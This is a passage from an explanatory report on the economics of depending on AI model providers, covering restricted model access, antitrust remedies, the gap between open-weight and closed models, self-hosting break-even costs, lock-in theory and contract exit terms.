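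The effect on outsiders is more relevant to application companies. Many large software makers pay independent researchers a bounty for each flaw they report. These researchers could not use the restricted model and now competed with the partners' own staff, who could. After the launch, researchers who had previously worked only on the partners' software reported 57% fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in other companies' software. Researchers were no less likely to be active in a given month.

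The outside researchers therefore moved to work that the restricted model hadn't reached. An application company without the best model might do the same by serving customers the provider and its partners ignore. But Mosk counts flaws, not income, so the researchers may have earned less for the same effort. They also have less work to move to as access widens, and in June Anthropic gave access to about 150 more organisations.

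Anthropic chose the partners, and they differ from the Chinese companies in many ways besides access. Mosk found no sign that the two groups were diverging before the partners got the model, and a comparison with large companies elsewhere served as a check until the programme expanded. The study measures the value of access to this model over the weaker AI tools the others had.

Limiting the model to partners doesn't show that Anthropic was trying to hold back competitors. The partners included Google and Microsoft, which compete with it in AI, and the exclusion of Chinese-owned companies predates the model. The stated purpose was to let defenders find flaws before attackers did. But a restriction made for safety can still favour the provider. According to 龙, Anthropic deliberately weakened the public version of its Fable model on cybersecurity tasks, and providers needn't apply such limits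 to models inside their own applications. A security company that rents Fable could then lose to Anthropic's own security product, although nobody intended it.

### The case that the market stays open

Defenders of partnerships between big technology companies and AI developers argue that they mostly divide the work efficiently. The technology companies supply money and computing power, the developers supply expertise, and the agreements are usually not exclusive. Anthropic, for example, sells its models through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. This is a good answer to the fear that one cloud company will gain exclusive control of a developer. It is less relevant to Cursor, which has no stake in its provider and no computing power that the provider needs.

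Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Is GenAI Heading for a Tech Monopoly?* summarises survey research by Asoni and colleagues, one of whom works at the institute. They found widespread use of several models and about 1,600 active application companies. They also see a weaker tendency towards a single winner than in social media, partly because each answer costs money to produce. Newcomers can therefore compete on price rather than against an established free service.

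Expansion into another layer can also increase competition. Nvidia's partnership with CoreWeave, a newer cloud company, created a competitor for Amazon and Microsoft. Claude Code gave programmers a third major choice besides Copilot and Cursor, which helped programmers but hurt Cursor.

Easy entry doesn't guarantee profit, however. A market can have 1,600 application companies because many investors are willing to lose money at once. Customers benefit even if the companies lose money, but the owners benefit only if the provider leaves them a margin.

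### Remedies and their costs

Besanson proposes four rules for providers that compete with developers who depend heavily on them and that demonstrably discriminate against those developers. The rules would apply only where switching providers is costly.

The equal-service rule would require a provider to give similar customers the same quality of service as its own application and to publish its speeds, error rates and usage limits. Auditors could check this by sending identical requests through a customer's connection and the provider's application at the same time. The routing rule would require a provider whose assistant chooses tools for users to record which tools were eligible and why the assistant chose the one it did. A third rule would require fair terms, so a provider could not charge competitors more or punish customers for also using another provider. Finally, a provider that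 reserves a model for some customers would have to publish its reasons, give access to everyone with a comparable need and set out the conditions for wider release.

In his view, Project Glasswing met the last rule because it had a stated purpose, its partners included competitors, and Anthropic had committed to a wider release once safeguards were ready. Mosk notes, however, that Anthropic said it would not make Mythos Preview itself generally available. The two statements can be consistent if the wider release is of a later model, but then the rule would do little for a company that needs the better model now.

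Equal service is difficult to audit because a provider's own application adds instructions, search and stored results that outside developers don't get, and some of these are legitimate product features. Besanson concedes that perfectly equal service would discourage investment, because a provider that builds better systems partly for its own product would have to share all the benefit. He suggests tolerating a gap of 10% to 15%, but that range is his judgement, not a result of the model. His estimate that discrimination costs society $35 billion to $95 billion a year rests on an assumed loss per user and the same unreliable gaps, so it doesn't help regulators decide.

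Requiring a provider to offer rivals its best service could lead the provider to stop selling its best model to anyone and use it only in its own products. Forcing the provider to sell the model would be a much bigger step, and harder to defend if the model is dangerous when misused.

Narayanan and Kapur would start with portability (letting customers take their stored context elsewhere), common technical standards, and clear information about switching costs, all in place before lock-in grows. Large buyers can already demand portability before they sign, so a rule would mostly help small ones. The rule might achieve little if one product's memory is useless to another, and a standard set too early could entrench the wrong format.

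In *Antitrust & AI supply chains*, Stucke and Ezrachi also favour early action, arguing that fines did too little and lawsuits came too late to restore competition in search and social media, and that keeping a market open is far easier than reopening it. In the competitive market they describe, no company operates at more than one layer of the supply chain. Brookings rejects a ban on providers selling applications because providers bring skills that customers value. It prefers a rule against unreasonable discrimination between similar customers.

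### What competition authorities are doing

Antitrust authorities have concentrated on other layers of the industry. *AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026) reports that the US Federal Trade Commission is investigating whether Arm is misusing control of its processor designs as it starts to compete in data-centre chips. The Justice Department is asking about Nvidia's $12.93 billion purchase of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. Regulators fear that it could tie developers who use the site to Nvidia chips.

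Nvidia's Hugging Face deal matters to application companies because open-weight models are their best alternative to a provider that competes with them. European regulators are examining Nvidia's promise to keep Hugging Face's site open to other companies' chips. Hugging Face's annual revenue is only $150 million, too little to trigger an automatic review under EU merger rules. An EU court is due to rule in December 2026 on a similar question about Nvidia's earlier purchase of Run:ai.

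American law gives an application company little protection if its provider cuts it off. Brookings explains that refusing to deal with a competitor isn't necessarily illegal, even for a monopolist, and that preventing this would probably require a new law. Congress considered one in 2022, the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, but Brookings doesn't expect Congress to pass anything similar soon. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft all donate to Brookings, which says that donors don't influence its findings.

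## Reducing dependence and what it costs

An adopter has little legal protection against a provider that cuts it off, so it has to protect itself. It can use several providers, run an open-weight model, train its own model or negotiate better terms for leaving.

| Response | Price | Quality | Control | Fixed cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several providers behind a routing layer | Lower, especially if cheap models do the easy work | As good as the best rented model, if the firm matches models to jobs well | The firm can drop any one provider but still rents | Testing every model it keeps ready |
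| Running an open-weight model | Lower only at high volume | Months behind the best closed models | The firm decides when the model changes | Servers and engineers |
| Training its own model | Lower on high-volume tasks | Can be better on a narrow task, but ages quickly | Rivals can't rent the same model | Often millions of dollars |
| Exit and portability terms | Probably a smaller discount | Unchanged | The firm can leave with its records | Negotiating time |

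### Several providers behind a routing layer

A routing layer passes each request from a firm's programs to one of several models. A firm can use an existing routing layer, such as OpenRouter's, or build its own.

Excluding the runtime charge, the coding session in Anthropic's price list costs $1.00 on Claude Fable 5.2, 50 cents on Opus 5.5 and 1.25 cents on Haiku 5.5. A firm that runs 100,000 such sessions a month on Fable pays $100,000. If Haiku can handle 80,000 of them, the bill falls to $21,000. If 5% of the Haiku sessions fail and the firm repeats them on Fable, the bill rises to $25,000.

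Unnoticed failures are more dangerous. If 1% of the Haiku sessions contain a hidden mistake that costs $100 to fix later, the mistakes cost $80,000 a month, more than the $75,000 saved.

Keeping an extra provider ready also costs money. If retesting a model costs $50,000 and providers withdraw a typical version after 16 months, keeping a spare tested costs $37,500 a year. A firm that splits its spending may also lose a volume discount. On $5 million of work a year, a 20% discount is worth $1 million.

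### How far behind open-weight models are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag by finding when a closed model sold to the public first matched the best open-weight model's score on an index of tests. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. A firm that downloaded Kimi that week got roughly the capability Anthropic's customers had at the start of September.

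Open-weight models trail closed ones by more on some kinds of work. The research group Epoch AI estimated in May that open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January, but its page *Open-weight models* also reports a gap of about seven months in working out furniture assembly from photos. Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the leading open-weight model for cybersecurity, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the best closed models of six to seven months before. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the British government's AI Security Institute measured a gap of four to seven months for two models slightly older than GLM-5.3, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

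Public tests may overstate how good open-weight models are. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models trailed closed ones by four to six months on tests with published questions and by eight to ten months on private tests. Developers can train on published questions, even by accident, so a firm's own tests are a better guide.

Closed models also have an advantage on long tasks. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), both closed and open-weight models can do jobs that take less than eight hours, but open-weight models become able to do jobs of eight to twelve hours about four months later than closed ones.

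For an application company, a small difference in quality can matter more than a cheaper model. In the two-firm example, suppose A rents a closed model and B runs an open-weight one. Customers value A's product $9 more, and B spends $5 less on each customer. A then earns $16.40 and B $13.70, whereas each would earn $15 with the same model. B earns more than A only if its model saves more than $9 per customer. This doesn't apply to a firm that uses AI for internal paperwork, because its customers never see which model it chose.

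### Lower prices for firms that never switch

An open-weight model can lower the price a firm pays for a closed one, because many companies can host the open model and compete on price. In the earlier bargaining example, a firm whose only alternative was a closed rival with high margins paid about $3.85 million a year. If the firm had refused its provider's offer, it would have had $3.3 million left.

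Suppose a hosting company now offers an open-weight model for $1.2 million. The model is worth $7 million to the firm, and moving to it costs $1 million. If the firm left its current provider, it would now get $4.8 million, so the provider has to lower its price to $3.1 million. The firm saves $750,000 a year without using the open-weight model. An open-weight model worth less than $5.5 million would not have lowered the price, because the closed rival would still be the better alternative.

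DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese open-weight model released in January 2025, was much cheaper than a comparable OpenAI model. Zhao (2025) reports in *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value* that DeepSeek charged $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens, while OpenAI charged $15 and $60. OpenAI, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent cut prices in the following weeks, but prices were already falling, so the cuts can't all be attributed to DeepSeek.

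Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, describes a recurring pattern in which a task becomes much cheaper once an open-weight model can do it, while closed models move on to more valuable tasks. If this pattern holds, firms that use AI for ordinary work benefit most.

This pressure on prices lasts only as long as somebody keeps releasing good open-weight models. Azoulay and colleagues had hoped Meta would provide them, and it released its Llama models widely through 2025. But *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* notes that Meta launched Muse Spark in 2026 without downloadable weights. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai at first gave only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3. A firm can keep a model it has already downloaded, but it has no guarantee that newer ones will be released.

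### When running a model beats renting one

A firm that runs an open-weight model itself pays mostly fixed costs instead of a bill that grows with use. Zhao cites estimates that the graphics processors needed to run a compressed version of DeepSeek's largest R1 model cost $100,000 to $120,000. Suppose a complete server costs $180,000 and the firm buys two, so that work can continue if one fails. Spread over three years, the servers cost $10,000 a month, and power and space add $2,000. Two engineers at $18,000 a month each, including overheads, bring the total to $48,000 a month.

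Suppose also that the two servers, running day and night, can handle 150,000 of the coding sessions a month, and that the open-weight model does the work well enough. Each additional pair of servers costs another $12,000 a month but needs no extra staff.

| Alternative | Price per session | Sessions a month at which the firm's own servers break even |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $1.00 | 48,000 |
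| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50 cents | 96,000 |
| The same open-weight model from a hosting company | 30 cents (assumed) | 200,000 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.25 cents | Never |

At 96,000 sessions a month, the firm would spend $576,000 a year on Opus. Roughly 11,900 customers each spend at least $100,000 with Anthropic, and the firm would spend nearly six times that minimum. Most adopters are far too small to reach that volume. The servers are never cheaper than Haiku, because they cost 8 cents a session even when they are always busy. To spend less than it would on Haiku, a firm with simple work would have to run a much smaller model on cheaper machines.

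Leaving out the cost of the engineers would be badly misleading, because it would lower the break-even point against Opus to 24,000 sessions. The timing of requests matters almost as much. If they all arrive during a 50-hour working week, each pair of servers can handle only about 45,000 sessions a month, and the break-even point rises to 168,000.

If the open-weight model also gets five more sessions in every hundred wrong, and each mistake costs $3 to fix, the firm loses an average of 15 cents a session. Even with its servers running around the clock, it then needs about 137,000 sessions a month to break even.

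Falling prices make buying servers even riskier. At the rate Zhang and colleagues estimated, work that costs 50 cents on Opus would cost 15 cents a year later, and the break-even point would rise from 96,000 sessions to 560,000. Newer open-weight models may do more work on the same servers, which would offset part of the rise.

For many firms, paying a company to host an open-weight model is a better choice. The firm needs no servers and can move the same model to another host if the price rises, but it still has to send its data to the host. A hospital that can't send records outside might run its own model even at a loss.

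### What DeepSeek's release did to share prices

Zhao used the release of R1 to test whether investors expected adopters to gain from a capable model that firms could run themselves. The preliminary study covers 3,474 listed American companies, excluding AI developers and computer and chip companies. Zhao counted 733 of them as exposed to generative AI because someone mentioned it on their earnings calls in 2023 or 2024.

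Between January 21 and 28, 2025, the exposed companies' shares outperformed the others by about 1.2%, after adjustments for market movements, industry and company characteristics such as size and profitability. The difference was worth about $200 billion. Zhao examined AI providers and hardware suppliers separately, and they lost an average of 4.6%.

Several checks support the link with DeepSeek. The gains did not reverse over the following month. Companies that had talked only about older kinds of AI had no significant gains, and neither did companies that had talked about tariffs, a major topic that January. There was also no significant gap in the six trading days before the release. On later earnings calls, exposed companies were more likely to discuss using DeepSeek or similar models.

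The result is probably less certain than its reported statistics would suggest, because all the companies went through the same week and the share prices of companies that talk about AI may move together for unrelated reasons. Another possible explanation is that investors who sold chip shares after the release moved their money into software and services, where many exposed companies are. The industry adjustment removes only part of that effect.

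Zhao tried to separate the value of a cheaper model from the value of keeping data in-house. The gains were larger among small, young and financially constrained companies, which fits the cost explanation. They were also larger among companies that spend heavily on research, operate in service industries, or sell products similar to their competitors', which fits the privacy explanation because leaks would hurt these companies more.

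But the result for companies with close competitors is surprising, because in the two-firm example customers receive the whole saving when both firms get the same cheaper model. Investors seem to have expected these companies to keep some of the gain, perhaps because privacy concerns had kept them from using AI at all. The study can't show whether investors were right, since it measures their expectations over a few weeks rather than the companies' profits.

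### How experience becomes lock-in

An adopter's staff learn how to get good results from a model by using it, and some of that skill is useless with other models. Xu, Wang, Chen and Xie build a theory around this in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, where one provider serves an adopter in the first period and a rival with a cheap model arrives in the second. The provider chooses its fee and its openness, meaning how much it publishes to make its model easier to adapt. Some of what it publishes also makes the rival's model easier to adapt.

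If the two providers offer the same terms in the second period, the adopter stays with the first provider when

kQ ≥ η

Q is how much work the adopter did to adapt the model in the first period, k is how strongly that work builds skills useful only with this provider's models, and η is the provider's openness. The left side is the benefit of experience, and the right side is how much the provider's publications help anyone who leaves.

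Xu and colleagues find three strategies. If the adopter's experience matters little, the provider publishes everything, charges a high fee and lets the adopter leave. If it matters more, the provider keeps the high fee but publishes less, which makes leaving harder. If it matters a great deal, the provider cuts its fee to encourage use and can be fairly open, because the adopter's experience will keep it from leaving. The figures below come from applying the paper's formulas to the settings of one of its examples.

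| Strength of learning (k) | Fee in the first period | Openness (maximum 1.5) | Does the adopter stay? | Adopter's profit over both periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2.5 | 1.50 | No | 35.5 |
| 0.20 | 2.5 | 0.33 | Yes | 19.0 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.29 | Yes | 40.5 |

The adopter does worst in the middle case, where it pays the high fee, gets little help and still doesn't leave. It does best where learning is strongest, because the provider charges a low fee to win its future business. Lock-in can therefore benefit an adopter if the provider has to compensate the adopter in advance.

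In the last case, a rule forcing the provider to be fully open would reduce the adopter's profit from 40.5 to 35.5, because the provider could no longer keep the adopter and would go back to the high fee. Xu and colleagues find that this problem can disappear if experience transfers between models.

The theory assumes that the two models are equally capable, that the rival always charges the low fee, and that the adopter ignores lock-in when it decides how much work to put in. A firm could check how portable its skills are by giving the same job on an unfamiliar model to a team that knows its current model well and to a team new to AI. If the experienced team finishes no faster, most of what it learned applies only to one provider's models.

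### Training a model while renting another

An application company can record how its users respond to a rented model, then use that record to train its own. Negative margins pushed Cursor to turn to its own models. By then its users had been accepting and rejecting suggestions for some time, so the losses had in effect paid for training data. Thomson Reuters already owned its legal content, but it too rented models while it developed its own, Thomson.

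Grogan (2026) argues in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that any lasting data advantage comes from customer deployments, because developers draw most of their general training text from the public internet. A firm without proprietary data can therefore build an advantage if it first wins customers with a rented model.

Suppose a start-up has 300 customers who each correct ten drafts every working day, or 3,000 corrections a day. Most will repeat earlier ones. If one in twenty is useful, the start-up needs 200 working days to collect 30,000 useful examples. Thomson Reuters reportedly spent 4,000 hours writing that many. At $75 an hour, those hours would cost $300,000, so a firm with money and experts could write the examples itself instead of waiting. A start-up with neither has to stay dependent on its provider for most of a year, during which the provider may launch a competing product.

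The start-up should save each customer's request, the final version a person approved, and what happened afterwards, so that the record is useful for training or testing any model.

The contract clauses against competing models or products, which Brookings compared, may limit this plan. Training on a provider's drafts is riskiest. Training an open-weight model on text written by the firm's own staff is safer, but it could still breach a broadly worded clause if the result competes with the provider. A firm should settle whether the contract allows its training plan before it signs, while it can still choose another provider.

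Only heavy users can recover the cost of a large training project. Zhao cites an estimate by the research firm Gartner that customising a leading model costs $5 million to $20 million up front, plus yearly costs for each user. Suppose a firm spends $5 million on a model that stays competitive for 16 months and runs it on its own servers, as in the break-even example. To break even against Opus at 50 cents a session, it needs about 841,000 sessions a month, equivalent to roughly $5 million of Opus tokens a year. That is more than twice the average spending of Anthropic customers who pay over $100,000.

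Using a smaller model for one frequent task can cost much less, which may be why Thomson is the default for only one high-volume feature of CoCounsel. This lowers the bill but leaves the firm dependent on outside models for its hardest work.

### Paying for the right to leave

A contract can give a firm some of the same protection without any engineering. Useful terms include long notice before the provider withdraws a model or ends the service, a copy of all stored documents and conversations in a format other software can read, and a fixed price for use beyond the committed amount.

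Providers have a reason to charge for terms that make leaving easy. Suppose a provider expects lock-in to bring it an extra $500,000 at each of the next two renewals. To win the customer, it might offer up to $1 million off the first year. If the customer insists on easy exit terms, the provider has less to gain later and less reason to offer the discount. On average, the customer may pay about the same either way.

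The terms still protect the customer from surprises such as a steep price increase at renewal. A small firm that can't negotiate can get part of this protection by paying month by month and keeping its records on its own systems.

### Losing access

A provider's service can fail for a few hours, or a government can block it overnight. Zhao cites research that measures what people lose without ChatGPT, using its outages and Italy's ban. If two providers each fail for 20 hours a year at unrelated times, both will be down together for about three minutes a year on average. Using two providers gives much less protection if both run on the same cloud.

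Outages alone may not justify keeping a second model ready. If a firm's service earns $1,500 an hour, 20 hours of outages a year cost $30,000, less than the $37,500 a year needed to keep a second model tested. But if an unprepared firm would need two months to replace a provider that cut it off, it would lose about $2.2 million. Even a 1% yearly chance of that adds $21,900 to the expected loss, bringing it to $51,900 a year and making the second model worth having.

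A firm can lose its provider because of a dispute it has no part in. Grogan reports that the US government designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February 2026 and excluded it from government contracts. Anthropic had sought assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). An appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation in September. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). A contractor that had built a Pentagon tool on Claude could therefore have lost its model.

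Grogan argues that governments should hold a model's weights themselves so that no vendor can withdraw it. There is some evidence from China, where OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT, that open-weight models can replace a model that isn't available. Zhao asked 925 listed Chinese companies about DeepSeek between March and July 2025, mostly in March, and 922 replied. About 23% said they had already deployed it, and another 32% said they planned to. The companies answered on public investor platforms, where they had a reason to appear up to date.

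But running a model on its own servers doesn't protect a firm from restrictions by its own government. According to Mozilla, the US government debated banning open-weight models in 2026 but decided against it. Zhao notes that even without a ban, American firms may avoid Chinese models for political or security reasons. By Raschka's measure, a firm that chose Amazon's Ergo over China's Kimi in December 2026 would have been 84 days further behind the best closed models.
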